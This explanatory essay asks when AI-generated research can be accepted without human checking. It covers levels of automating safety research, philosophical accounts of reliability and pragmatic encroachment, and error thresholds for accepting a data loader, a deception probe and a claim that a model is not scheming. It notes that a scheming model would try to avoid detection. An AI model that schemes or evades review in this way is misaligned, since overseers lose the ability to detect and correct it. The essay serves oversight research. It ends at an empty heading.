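# How reliable must automated research be before it is accepted without human checking?

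## What does it mean to accept automated research without checking it?

Automated research is scientific or engineering work that AI systems do with little human help. A research agent is a language model that can run programs and work on a task over many steps. It writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data and writes up a finding. AI companies now use these agents heavily to develop more AI. The agents produce work faster than people can read it, so later work will rely on some findings that nobody has read, because somebody trusts the process that produced them. This raises the questions of how trustworthy that process must be and whether the answer should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. These are partly engineering questions and partly an old philosophical question about when a person may rely on something she has not examined.

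The agents are useful but uneven. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still judge which results to pursue. A November follow-up with the same title (2026) estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Whole research projects remain harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

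Work piles up at the review stage. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. Ten months later, their output had roughly doubled. The load on each reviewer doubled too, and within months of the order automated reviewers covered more of the code changes than human reviewers did. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Developers did not reverse merged changes any more often than before, which may mean that the code was fine or that fewer people were looking for faults.

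That evidence came from commercial software at one firm, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that human review had also become less thorough in open-source AI projects. People still reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use, but by June 2026 they left fewer than half as many comments per line on those changes as in early 2024. The paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

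Accepting a result without checking it means using it as a basis for further work or decisions when no person has examined it. This differs from trusting another person's examination. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, let outside evaluators study how far AI speeds up its research, it redacted most of the evidence that they found most informative. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore have to trust METR about much of the evidence, but people at METR did see it. A result reviewed only by a second AI system is still unchecked in this sense, however useful the review is. A person who clicks "approve" by reflex hardly changes that, and Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless. A team that spot-checks one result in twenty learns something about the process but accepts the other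 nineteen unchecked.

### Three example results

Suppose that agents at an AI company hand in three results.

Result A is a new data-loading routine, the software that feeds training examples to the processors. The agent claims that it delivers the same examples as the old routine in less time. If that is false, a training run may crash, or the routine may silently skip some of the data. Either way, the company loses computing time and perhaps a few weeks.

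Result B is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer) as input and flags deceptive answers. The company uses the probe alongside other safety layers, such as a second model that monitors outputs and staff who investigate suspicious cases. A bad probe lets through deception that the other layers may still catch.

Result C is the claim that the company's next model is not scheming, meaning it is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. No single experiment could establish this, so agents would have to draw on a whole body of research to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that a given AI system is safe in a stated respect. The company would rely on this assessment to decide whether to release the model or give it more authority. If C is false, there may be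 no further check to catch the mistake.

The results differ in their stakes, meaning how much is lost if an accepted result is false compared with what is gained if it is true. They also differ in how easily anyone would discover that a result is false. People usually notice a broken data loader eventually, but a scheming model would try to avoid detection.

### From checking to deference

Human checking comes in degrees. *Automation collapse* (2024), by Geoffrey Irving and co-authors from the British government's AI safety institute, sorts plans for automating AI safety research into levels. The paper is about procedures for producing AI systems that are both capable and safe, but its levels fit a single result such as the probe well enough.

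At level 1 people design the method and AI systems fill in details. Researchers choose the kind of probe and how to train it, and an agent writes thousands of training examples. Perhaps nobody reads them all, but the researchers are satisfied that a few bad examples could not spoil the outcome. At level 2 the agent invents the detection method and the researchers judge it by its test scores. At level 3 they also read the method and the agent's scientific or mathematical argument that it works. At level 4 the researchers trust the AI systems to judge whether their own results are correct. The agent reports that the probe works, and the company installs it.

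Most of the post concerns level 2. Suppose the agent tries many detection methods and keeps the one that scores best. The score is reassuring only if the researchers have reason to think that the agent and tests together would expose a bad method. People must set out that reason in a safety argument, which faces the same obstacles as an argument for a method they had designed themselves. For example, human judges may make systematic errors that an agent's search will exploit. Level 2 therefore "collapses" into level 1, meaning that it deserves the same scrutiny. Level 3 avoids the collapse, but it requires people to follow AI-written arguments, which they lack the time to do.

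A reader generalises the point in a comment under the post. Evidence about a process comes either from inspecting its design or from running it, and anyone who runs it still needs an argument that the outputs they saw show what they want to know. This applies at least as strongly to level 4, which Irving and co-authors leave out of scope because it requires more capable systems than plans for automated safety research usually assume.

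Only level 4 is acceptance without checking. At the lower levels, a person examines something about the result itself, whether its design, its test scores or the reasoning behind it. At level 4, she relies only on what the agent says and what she knows about the agent. This may sound remote for Result C, but where engineers no longer read code and agents review each other's, a new data loader like Result A can go into service at level 4 without anyone deciding to skip the check.

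Company reporting can leave it unclear whether work belongs to level 3 or level 4. Anthropic rated 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 as work that Claude "leads". Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition requires a human to supervise the task and approve the outputs, but not to understand them. Such work could belong to either level, depending on how closely the approver checks the outputs. Bodkin and colleagues would keep AI research out of level 4 until somebody presents a strong safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use. They see no reason to treat AI review as adequate before then.

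### Accepting and believing

"Accept" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished acceptance from belief in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). On his account, believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true when considering it. Accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise, in some context, for deciding what to do or think, whether or not one feels it to be true. Unlike belief, which is largely involuntary, acceptance is a choice, so a lawyer may accept her client's innocence for the length of a trial while privately doubting it.

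An engineer who puts the new data loader into service has accepted it, even if she has no feeling about it. She can accept it for a small trial run and refuse it for the company's largest run without any change in her evidence or confidence. Similarly, an executive can be fairly sure that the next model is not scheming and still, without inconsistency, decline to use that as a premise for releasing it.

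Cohen also held that accepting something as a premise, unlike believing it, commits a person to what she sees follows from it. This is how one mistake spreads through research. If the loader drops some of the data, the fault affects every experiment that uses the loader and every conclusion that researchers draw from those experiments.

Few people would deny that what one accepts in this sense should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers disagree about whether what one is justified in believing also depends on this.

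### Trust in a process

Process reliabilism is the best-known explanation of why someone may be entitled to rely on a result without having seen the grounds for it. Alvin Goldman set it out in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979). It holds, roughly, that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Good eyesight in daylight meets this standard, but wishful thinking does not. The believer need not be able to explain why the process works, or even know that it does.

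For research agents, the tendency can be expressed as a number. If a process yields *n* results of a stated class and *k* of them are correct, its reliability over those results is *k/n* and its error rate is 1 − *k/n*. A reliabilist cares about the long-run value, and a short record gives only an estimate of it. A single correct result is weak evidence because it may be luck. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes Goldman's example of an espresso machine, in which a good cup makes the next cup more likely to be good if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine produced it by luck.

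The words "of a stated class" matter because reliability can vary widely between kinds of task. In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and at 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A record in monitoring is therefore poor evidence about that code. The success rate for too broad a class averages over unlike cases, while too narrow a class has little or no record. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the class the generality problem. It is most serious for Result C, because hardly any claims of that kind have been settled as true or false.

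Whether to accept results without checking depends on what share of the results an agent hands in as finished are correct. A success rate over all attempted tasks doesn't give that share, because it doesn't distinguish wrong results from visible failures, which waste time but mislead nobody.

Durán and Formanek wrote about computer simulations, which raised the same difficulty earlier. They start from Paul Humphreys's notion of epistemic opacity, which says that a process is opaque to a person if she does not know all the steps that matter to its justification. A large simulation has too many steps for any human to survey, so if justification required surveying them, nobody would be justified in believing most simulation results. Durán and Formanek reply with computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process.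 They expect much of this to apply to other uses of computers, provided that suitable methods exist for showing reliability.

Under Goldman's standard reliabilism, nobody has to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require a researcher who calls a procedure reliable to give reasons. Their version is more useful to a company deciding what to accept unread, because an agent might be excellent without the company being able to tell.

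Durán and Formanek name four sources of such reasons. The first is verification and validation. Verification means checking whether a program correctly implements the intended model, and validation means checking whether its output matches the world closely enough for the intended use. The second is robustness analysis, the search for results that persist across differently built models. For example, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when infections would peak, although one had 5% to 10% more of the population affected. The other two sources are a technique's record of success and failure, and expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger than expert judgment, which can be idiosyncratic, but they offer no measure of how much each source adds.

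With research agents, this evidence has to be about the agent rather than the particular result, because evidence about the result would mean that somebody had checked it. For Result A, the company can collect earlier routines by the same agent, run each against the code it replaced, and count the faults. For Result B, it can have several agents build probes independently and compare them, although agents that run on the same underlying model may share their mistakes. For Result C, there is little to validate against, since nobody has a set of powerful models known for certain to be scheming or not. Durán and Formanek observe that climate science, where validation data are scarce, has to rely more on expert knowledge. Result C looks similar, but the experts it would rely on are the people who are ceasing to read the work.

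In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) accepts that language models can pass on information reliably, but argues that people who take correct answers without the reasons behind them lose comprehension, and with it some of their ability to do their jobs. That loss seems bearable for a data loader. The reasons matter more for Result C, because they would show whether the claim still holds after the model or its circumstances change.

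Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the general approach but find two faults in it. They argue that reliability belongs to the person and the system together. When a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may be certain there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits stays cautious. The same output is then part of an unreliable process for the novice and a reliable one for the more informed user. Even when nobody reads a result, somebody still decides which classes of result to accept unread, and that decision can be naive or well informed.

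Schmidt and Blatt also object that computational reliabilism sets no threshold for acceptance, meaning the highest error probability at which accepting a result is still justified. The minimum requirement would be that true results outnumber false ones, but they note that many uses require far more, with separate limits for false positives and false negatives (for the probe, false alarms and missed deceptions). They want these limits to vary with the moral stakes. An agent that is right 51 times in 100 would count as reliable under the minimum requirement, but no company would deploy even a data loader with that error rate.

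## Does the cost of being wrong change what one is justified in believing?

Schmidt and Blatt ask for reliability requirements that vary with moral stakes, which connects to an older dispute about whether stakes affect justified belief. Suppose an engineer and an executive have the same evidence that a model is not scheming, but only the executive has to decide whether to release it. Pragmatic encroachment is the view that practical stakes affect whether a person knows something or is justified in believing it. On this view, the engineer might be justified in believing that the model is not scheming while the executive is not. Purists hold that knowledge and justification depend only on evidence and other truth-related factors, so the same evidence must justify both of them or neither.

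### The bank cases

The standard examples come from Keith DeRose's "Contextualism and Knowledge Attributions" (1992), and Jason Stanley reworked them in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005). *Banks, Bosses, and Bears* (Leary 2021) adapts its version from both. Hannah is driving home on a Friday afternoon and plans to deposit her pay cheque, but the lines at the bank are long. It crosses her mind that the bank's hours may have changed, but she remembers it being open on a Saturday in the past, so she believes it will be open tomorrow and drives home. In one case, she wanted to stop only because the bank was on her way. In the other, she may lose her home unless the money is in her account by Sunday.

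Defenders of encroachment say that Hannah knows in the first version, but not in the second, that the bank will be open. Her memory is equally good in both, and the bank may well open in both, so on their view the difference in what she knows comes only from what she stands to lose.

DeRose drew a different conclusion. As a contextualist, he thinks the word "know" expresses a stricter standard in some conversations than in others, so the stakes change what a speaker means by the word, while Hannah's own epistemic position may stay the same. Kim (2017), in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, describes Jennifer Nagel's psychological explanation. People with a lot to lose think harder before they settle a question and end up less confident, so Hannah might fail to know simply because she no longer quite believes. But we can stipulate that she does believe, since she drives home, and her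 decision still looks rash.

Result A, the new data loader, gives the same pair of cases. An engineer has seen the agent write twenty faultless routines. If she is about to try the new one for an afternoon, she seems to know that it works. If she is about to start the company's largest training run with it, "I know it works" sounds too strong, although her evidence is the same.

Such stories are weak evidence on their own. A reader who feels that Hannah is at fault may be reacting to her driving home rather than to her belief. The case for encroachment therefore rests mainly on an argument that connects belief and action.

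### From acting to believing

*Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know* (Fantl and McGrath, 2014) begins with a story by the Victorian mathematician William Clifford. A shipowner suspects that his old ship needs an overhaul. He talks himself out of his doubts, sends her to sea full of emigrants, and collects the insurance when she sinks. Clifford blamed him for the belief as well as the voyage, and thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Fantl and McGrath draw from this the principle that if a person's belief is justified, her support for it is strong enough to justify acting on it. The principle concerns only the strength of the support. A thief may have excellent evidence that a bank has poor security, but robbing it is still wrong for reasons unrelated to evidence.

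A visitor to a nautical museum reads on a placard that an iron three-master launched in 1877 is still seaworthy, and walks on. It seems fair to say that she knows the ship is seaworthy. But a shipowner with only that placard to go on should not put hundreds of emigrants aboard. By the link, he is not justified in believing that the ship is seaworthy, although he has the same evidence as the visitor.

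In general form, the argument runs:

1. If a person is justified in believing something, her support for it is good enough for her to act on it in her situation.
2. Support that falls short of certainty can be good enough to act on when little is at stake, and not good enough when a great deal is.
3. So, unless justification requires certainty, the stakes can affect whether she is justified.

Fantl and McGrath (2019), in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, give the same argument for knowledge. They stress that it shows only that in some pairs of cases a difference in stakes is enough to change whether someone knows something, not that higher stakes always make knowledge harder to get. They add that someone who thinks knowledge requires certainty can accept the link between knowledge and action but reject pragmatic encroachment, because a person who is certain of something can act on it whatever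 the stakes.

Few people avoid encroachment by requiring certainty for justified belief, and Fantl and McGrath (2012), in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, explain why with a bet that today is Tuesday. The bet pays one euro if it is Tuesday and ends the world if it isn't. Nobody should take it, however sure they feel, so if being certain means that one should take such a bet, hardly anyone is certain what day it is. If justified belief required certainty, people would have very few justified beliefs, and presumably none about machine learning experiments. Fantl and McGrath say they accept encroachment reluctantly, because they find the link between justified belief and action attractive and know of no adequate defence of the certainty requirement.

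The argument therefore depends on the link, which they defend in small steps. If the shipowner knows that the ship is seaworthy, he can use that as a reason to believe that it will return safely from a modest voyage. He can also use it as a reason to believe that an inspection would waste money, since a seaworthy ship would pass. And if he has a reason to believe that, he has a reason to skip the inspection. A listener who accepted one step but balked at the next would sound obtuse.

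The argument still has a gap, because the ship's seaworthiness might be a reason to skip the inspection and yet be outweighed by the risk of drowning the passengers. Fantl and McGrath reply that nobody weighs those two things against each other. It sounds absurd to say that the ship is seaworthy but that the serious risk that she isn't matters more. A walker, by contrast, can weigh the shorter route across a frozen pond against the chance of slipping. Fantl and McGrath think that once the risk matters, the shipowner can no longer count the ship's seaworthiness among his reasons at all.

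People say things like "It's seaworthy, but I'd better check, just in case." Fantl and McGrath think the speaker is vacillating, in that she makes the claim, finds she can't commit to it, and backs away. That may be right for someone wondering at night whether her computer has backed up a file. It is less convincing for a case that Kim takes from Jessica Brown, in which a surgeon has studied the chart, knows that the left kidney is the one to remove, and looks at the chart again just before operating. A surgeon who does this with every patient need not be unsure about any of them. If she knows which kidney it is and still ought to check, then knowing something is not always enough to justify acting on it without checking.

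Fantl and McGrath's 2012 paper concludes that a claim's status as a reason for believing other things, like its status as knowledge, either requires certainty or varies with the stakes. Suppose they are right, and an executive's evidence for Result C, the claim that the next model is not scheming, is too weak for her to release the model. Then she also can't treat C as settled when reasoning about other matters, such as whether to believe the model's reports about its own experiments. The stakes of the release decision would therefore also restrict the research that builds on C.

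### How purists answer

Baron Reed offers a direct counterexample to the link in *Practical Matters Do Not Affect Whether You Know* (2014), his reply to Fantl and McGrath. A volunteer in a study of stress and memory is asked when Julius Caesar was born. He gets a jelly bean if he answers correctly, a horrible electric shock if he answers wrongly, and nothing if he doesn't answer. He remembers that it was 100 BC and tells himself that he knows it, but he says nothing. His silence seems sensible, and it doesn't seem to show that he no longer knows the date.

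Reed proposes instead that knowledge comes in degrees. Knowing something requires a minimum level of justification, and a person can have much more than that. Two diners hear a waiter say that a cake contains no nuts, and one of them has a deadly nut allergy. Both know that the cake is free of nuts, but the allergic diner needs a higher degree of knowledge before she eats it. People may deny that she knows because they usually use "know" for whatever degree of knowledge is useful at the time. On this account, high stakes raise the degree of knowledge needed to act but don't change the minimum justification needed to know.

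According to Reed, Fantl and McGrath concede that the volunteer may naturally say he knows the date, but add that nobody would be surprised if he denied knowing it. The example therefore doesn't clearly favor either side. Reed has a stronger one, in which the volunteer plays two games at once. The second pays $1,000 for the right answer, and the penalty for a wrong one is a slap on the wrist. He should answer in the second game and stay silent in the first. If it is reasonable to act on something exactly when one knows it, as Stanley and John Hawthorne proposed, then he both knows and doesn't know the date.

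Laboratories are regularly in this position. A company may use Result B, the deception probe, both to sort transcripts for a researcher to review and to help decide on a release. Its evidence may be good enough for sorting but not for the release decision. Reed grants that the contradiction is less clear for Fantl and McGrath's own principle, under which knowledge is enough for action but isn't necessarily required for it. Their principle seems to have a different problem. It implies that if the probe's accuracy is too doubtful for the release decision, the company doesn't know that the probe works, even while it sensibly relies on it for sorting.

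Critics also complain that encroachment lets knowledge come and go too easily. Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne describe a passenger who is unsure whether a train stops where she needs to go, and an attendant who will charge $500 to tell her. It may be rational for her to board without asking, but it would be bizarre if the price had given her knowledge that the train stops there. If it could, a laboratory could come to know more about its results just because reviewers had become expensive. Fantl and McGrath deny that their view implies this. The passenger may have to risk boarding, but she still can't treat the train's route as settled. They do accept that a person can lose knowledge when an important appointment comes up and regain it when the appointment is cancelled. They compare this with a case that purists must accept, in which someone loses knowledge because of a forged e-mail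 and regains it when the forgery is discovered. That also feels too quick, so perhaps the feeling is a poor guide. The comparison gives them only limited support, because the forged e-mail is evidence about the matter in question, though misleading, whereas the appointment is not.

Leary agrees with defenders of encroachment that when Hannah's house is at risk, she ought not to believe that the bank will be open, but thinks they have mistaken the kind of "ought". Some reasons for an attitude bear on whether it is fitting, as a boss's intelligence is a reason to admire her. Others bear only on whether the attitude would be useful, such as the prospect of a promotion for admiring the boss. Leary holds that evidence bears on whether a belief is fitting, while stakes bear only on whether it is useful. On this view, Hannah is equally justified in both versions of the case, but in the risky one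 she has a strong practical reason to withhold belief.

Mark Schroeder argued that some reasons to withhold belief are not evidence, and that the cost of being wrong could be one of them. For example, a patient whose biopsy results arrive tomorrow has a reason to wait before believing that he is healthy, although the timing of the results is not evidence about his health. Leary replies that the chance of believing something false differs from the chance that something bad will happen as a result. Someone waiting for an e-mail to confirm the delivery date of some paper towels also has a reason to wait, even though being wrong would do her no harm.

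Leary then shows that other attitudes can be risky in the way that Hannah's belief is. A biologist meets a bear that is almost certainly of a harmless species, but there is a small chance that it belongs to a species that attacks people who show no fear. That chance gives her a practical reason to be afraid, but it doesn't make the bear more dangerous or her calm less fitting. If risk works this way for fear, it is hard to see why it should work differently for belief. A defender of encroachment could answer that belief is more closely tied to action than fear is, but then the argument would depend entirely on that tie.

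Quanbeck and Worsnip's *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* (2025) lists several difficulties for views like Leary's. People can't bring themselves to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 for a million dollars, which suggests that practical benefits are not reasons for belief. Such views also allow evidence to require a belief that practical considerations forbid. Finally, it isn't clear how to add practical reasons and evidence together, because a person with equally good practical reasons for two options may choose either, while a person with equally good evidence on both sides should suspend judgment.

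Quanbeck and Worsnip's own proposal avoids most of this by giving practical reasons a smaller role. Two football fans, Liam and Noel, use the same statistical model, which gives Manchester City a 90% chance of beating Norwich. Both are rightly 90% confident that City will win, but Liam also believes it outright, while Noel suspends judgment. Quanbeck and Worsnip think neither makes a mistake, because there is no single correct balance between gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones. On their view, strong but fallible evidence often permits belief without requiring it, and practical considerations can then settle whether to believe or suspend judgment. A traveller whose career depends on reaching a particular town should not believe a stranger's remark about where the train stops. Believing it would be a practical mistake, but not an epistemic one.

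This view fits automated research well, since the evidence for an agent's finding will often be strong but fallible. An executive can suspend judgment on Result C without ignoring evidence or being irrational by any purist standard. Quanbeck and Worsnip admit that evidence and stakes can still conflict in some cases. If the evidence for C became strong enough to require belief, the stakes might still be a reason not to believe it. They also leave open where the range of permitted attitudes begins and ends, so a laboratory can't use their view to work out how much evidence to ask for.

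### What people say about the cases

If the bank cases are to support encroachment, people other than philosophers should share the reaction to them. But Quanbeck and Worsnip cite three early studies, all from 2010, in which high stakes had a weak or negligible effect on judgments about knowledge, and in 2017 Kim still considered the experimental results inconclusive.

Rose, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2019) then ran a much broader test in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*. They gave high-stakes and low-stakes versions of the bank story to people in more than a dozen countries and compared how readily people attributed knowledge. They found little evidence that the stakes had any substantial effect. Because the sample was so broad, the result is hard to explain by one language or culture.

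Ángel Pinillos had found an effect with a different design in *Knowledge, Experiments, and Practical Interests* (2012). He asked how much evidence a person would need in order to know something, instead of fixing the evidence and asking whether the person knows. Participants read about a student checking an essay for typos and said how many times he would have to proofread it before he knew there were none. The median answer was two when little depended on the essay and five when a lot did.

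This difference is probably not about knowledge. Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer found a similar pattern when they replaced "knows" with other verbs, such as "believes". Participants may have been saying how often the student ought to proofread, which everyone agrees depends on the stakes. On balance, the experiments count against using the bank cases as evidence for encroachment. They weaken Fantl and McGrath's argument from action much less, because it relies only on the judgment that people in high-stakes situations should check before they act.

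### What higher stakes demand of a process

Schmidt and Blatt apply encroachment to Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism without trying to settle the dispute between encroachment and purism. They claim that if encroachment is true, it has two consequences for anyone who relies on an opaque system.

The first concerns the process itself. As the moral stakes rise, the process must produce a higher rate of true beliefs to count as reliable. A process that is right 98% of the time might justify belief when the stakes are low but not in medical diagnosis. (The figure is only an illustration, as they give no numbers.) The process includes the person who interprets the output, so better training for users can help to meet the requirement, as can better software.

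The second consequence concerns the reasons a person can give for thinking the process reliable. A process can be reliable without anyone having evidence that it is. Suppose that an agent's results are correct 99.9% of the time, but the company has examined only twenty of them and found no errors. This is weak evidence of such high reliability, because an agent that was wrong one time in ten would also produce twenty correct results about 12% of the time. Schmidt and Blatt call the reliability of the process external justification, and the reasons a person can give for thinking it reliable internal justification. They argue that higher stakes raise the requirements for both, so the process has to be right more often and the person who trusts it has to give a more elaborate account of why she does.

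A change that helps meet one of the two requirements may not help meet the other. Replacing an agent with a better one may raise reliability, but the company loses the track record that supported trust in the old one. Spending a month auditing the old agent gives the company better reasons for trusting it but doesn't make it more reliable. The company might accept weak reasons for trusting the agent with Result A, since it will soon notice many of the agent's errors. For Result C, weak reasons leave the company unable to tell a good process from a bad one until it is too late.

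A purist can use this distinction to explain the bank cases. Kim reports Timothy Williamson's suggestion that a person in a high-stakes case may know something without knowing that she knows it, and that others judge her more harshly for lacking this second kind of knowledge when the stakes are high. On this account, Hannah may know that the bank will be open, but she ought to be in a position to know that she knows before she risks her house on it. A company deciding on a release is in a similar situation if its agents are reliable but it has no good evidence that they are.

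Schmidt and Blatt's rescue robot comes from KIARA, a German research project that helps emergency services deal with hazards such as dirty bombs. A police officer steers the robot through a suspected bomb laboratory, and the robot maps the radiation. A mistake could put the officer and the public in extreme danger, so a very high proportion of the beliefs she forms from the map must be true. Whether they are depends partly on how well she understands the map's limits. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory radiation can also come from other sources. Gamma rays may also mask alpha or beta rays, which then don't show on the map. An officer who doesn't know this will form false beliefs even though the robot is working as designed.

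The officer can't investigate all this herself. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to the robot's software, and she has no way to judge their work. Schmidt and Blatt therefore give a central role to certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards and are themselves scrutinised by other experts. Developers would have to give the certifier a "construction model" describing the main design choices and components, how the components interact, the problems the developers expect in use, and what they have done about them. The certifier would assess users' training as well as the machine, and might run something like a clinical trial. A certificate then gives the officer, her commander and the public a reason for trust that none of them could have produced alone.

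For research agents, a construction model could describe the underlying language model, the tools it can use, and the kinds of task it tends to fail at. A certifier could examine how the company's staff select and use the agent's results. But certification works only if the certifier is independent and others can check its work, and AI companies keep much of the relevant evidence private. Schmidt and Blatt also doubt that reliability is always enough in sensitive uses. They think people may in some cases be owed an explanation of the result, which a high success rate can't supply.

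Their account applies less directly where no person forms a belief about the result. One agent may use another agent's data loader without anybody considering whether it works. A person can still have, or lack, a justified belief that the agents are reliable for this kind of work. So a purist could accept nearly all of Schmidt and Blatt's advice as a guide to when a company may rely on a process. She would deny only that a process stops producing justified beliefs when more depends on it.

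### Can a laboratory be justified when its members are not?

Often an organisation, rather than an individual, accepts a result. K. Brad Wray argued in "Collective Belief and Acceptance" (2001) that a group's so-called beliefs are better understood as acceptance, because a group adopts views in light of its goals. This account fits a laboratory, which can adopt a result as policy while its staff privately disagree about it.

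A group's view can differ from that of most of its members, as Christian List and Philip Pettit explain in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose three reviewers must decide on Result C, and agree that it is supported if and only if the tests would expose a scheming model and the agents ran the tests properly. Ann accepts both points, Ben accepts only the first, and Carla accepts only the second. Each point wins two to one, so a laboratory that votes point by point accepts C, although Ben and Carla both think it is unsupported.

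Whether the laboratory is justified depends on what its procedure adds to its members' individual judgments. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and err independently, their majority verdict will be right about 90% of the time. A laboratory could therefore meet a standard that none of its members meets alone, though a split vote is weaker evidence than a unanimous one. Jennifer Lackey is more restrictive, holding in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) that a group's belief is justified only if enough of the members who matter to its decisions justifiably believe it themselves and their pooled evidence would still support it. Otherwise a company could make itself justified by officially ignoring what its own scientists had found.

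Encroachment adds another way for the group and its members to differ in what they are justified in believing. The laboratory may have far more at stake than any one employee. Each employee might then be justified in believing C for the purposes of her own work, while the laboratory, with no more evidence, is not justified in believing it for the purposes of a release. So even if every employee reasonably believes a claim, an executive can't infer that the company may rely on it.

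The opposite case, in which the laboratory is justified although its members are not, offers little help with unread research. Pooling judgments works when different people have each examined something, so if nobody has examined Result C, there is nothing to pool. The laboratory's justification then has to come from evidence about the process, and somebody has to have gathered and understood that evidence.

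### What the dispute changes for acceptance

Acceptance in Cohen's sense is a choice, so a purist has no reason to deny that it should depend on the stakes. Both sides would agree with an executive who asks for better evidence before she relies on Result C. Fantl and McGrath would add that without that evidence she isn't justified in believing C. Reed would say that she may already know C, but not well enough to act on it.

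Both sides can also use the same records. Most defenders of encroachment think that stakes change how much evidence a person needs, not how strong her evidence is, so a laboratory can keep one estimate of how often its agents err on each kind of task and apply a stricter standard to it when a decision is more dangerous. The two views differ more over what happens to a result that fails the stricter standard. On a purist view, researchers can keep treating Result C as a justified belief and build low-risk experiments on it. If Fantl and McGrath are right, people who face the release decision can't treat C as settled in any of their reasoning, although they can still reason from the probability that it is true. Reasoning from the probability is safer on either view, because once a claim enters later work as plain fact, readers can no longer see its chance of error, and the people who build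 on that work may have much more to lose.

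## How does the cost of error set the required reliability?

A person who reasons from the probability that a result is wrong can also work out how high that probability can be before she should stop relying on the result. She can use the result unchecked, spend resources checking it and use it if it passes, or reject it. In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) describes readers of AI-written papers as facing the same choice between trusting, verifying and ignoring them.

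Doctors face a similar choice. As *The threshold model revisited* explains, Pauker and Kassirer asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating a patient and not treating. They also considered an imperfect test, which splits the single threshold into two, according to *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats at once above the higher one.

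### The break-even points

Let *p* be the probability that a result is wrong, *G* the gain from using it if it is true, and *L* the loss from using it if it is false. A check costs *c* and finds an error that is there with probability *d*, the catch rate. Rejecting the result counts as zero, and for now the check never raises a false alarm about a true result. The expected values are:

- accept unchecked: (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*
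- check first: (1 − *p*)*G* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*
- reject: 0

A true result brings the gain whether or not anyone checks it. A false result does damage *L* if nobody checks it. Checking prevents that damage except in the share 1 − *d* of false results that it misses.

Accepting a result is at least as good as rejecting it when *p* ≤ *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *p* is the chance that the result is wrong, *G* is the gain from accepting a correct result, and *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong one. For example, if the loss is 19 times the gain, *p* can be at most 5%.

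Accepting a result unchecked is at least as good as checking it when *p* ≤ *c*/(*dL*), because a check costs *c* and saves *pdL* on average (the chance of an error, times the chance that the check finds it, times the loss avoided). Accepting unchecked is the best option only when *p* meets both conditions, so the threshold is the smaller of the two values.

Checking first is at least as good as rejecting when *p* ≤ (*G* − *c*)/(*G* + (1 − *d*)*L*). When *p* is higher, even a result that passes the check is too risky to justify checking it.

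### The three results in numbers

The figures below are invented. Gains, losses and costs are in researcher-days (the value of one researcher's work for a day). Result A is the data loader, B is the deception probe, and C is the claim that the company's next model is not scheming.

| | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if true (*G*) | 5 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Loss if false (*L*) | 10 | 20,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
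| Cost of a check (*c*) | 1 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Catch rate (*d*) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Accept unchecked up to | 11% | 0.17% | 3 in a million |
| Check first up to | 67% | 11% | 1.4 in 10,000 |
| With no check available, accept up to | 33% | 4.8% | 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose the new data loader has a 5% chance of being faulty. Using it unchecked is worth 4.25 researcher-days on average and checking it first is worth 3.7, so the company should use it unchecked. At a 20% chance of a fault, the values are 2 and 2.8, so the company should check it first.

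An error probability of 1% would be more than low enough for Result A. For Result B it is six times too high, and skipping the check would lose the company about 100 researcher-days on average. For Result C it is so high that the company should reject the claim even if it passes the check.

The loss assigned to C, about four million years of one researcher's work, is a placeholder for a catastrophe whose true loss nobody knows. If the true loss were ten times larger, the threshold would be ten times lower, so nobody should adopt "three in a million" as a standard.

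It may be easier to find the cost of an error at which the decision would change than to estimate the cost itself. Lijo (2026) does this in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on whether AI assistance saves time. For Result C, suppose the evidence supports an error probability of 1 in 1,000. Skipping the check could then make sense only if a mistake cost less than about 3.3 million researcher-days. An executive who can't say exactly what a scheming model would cost may still be sure it would cost more than that.

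### What moves the threshold

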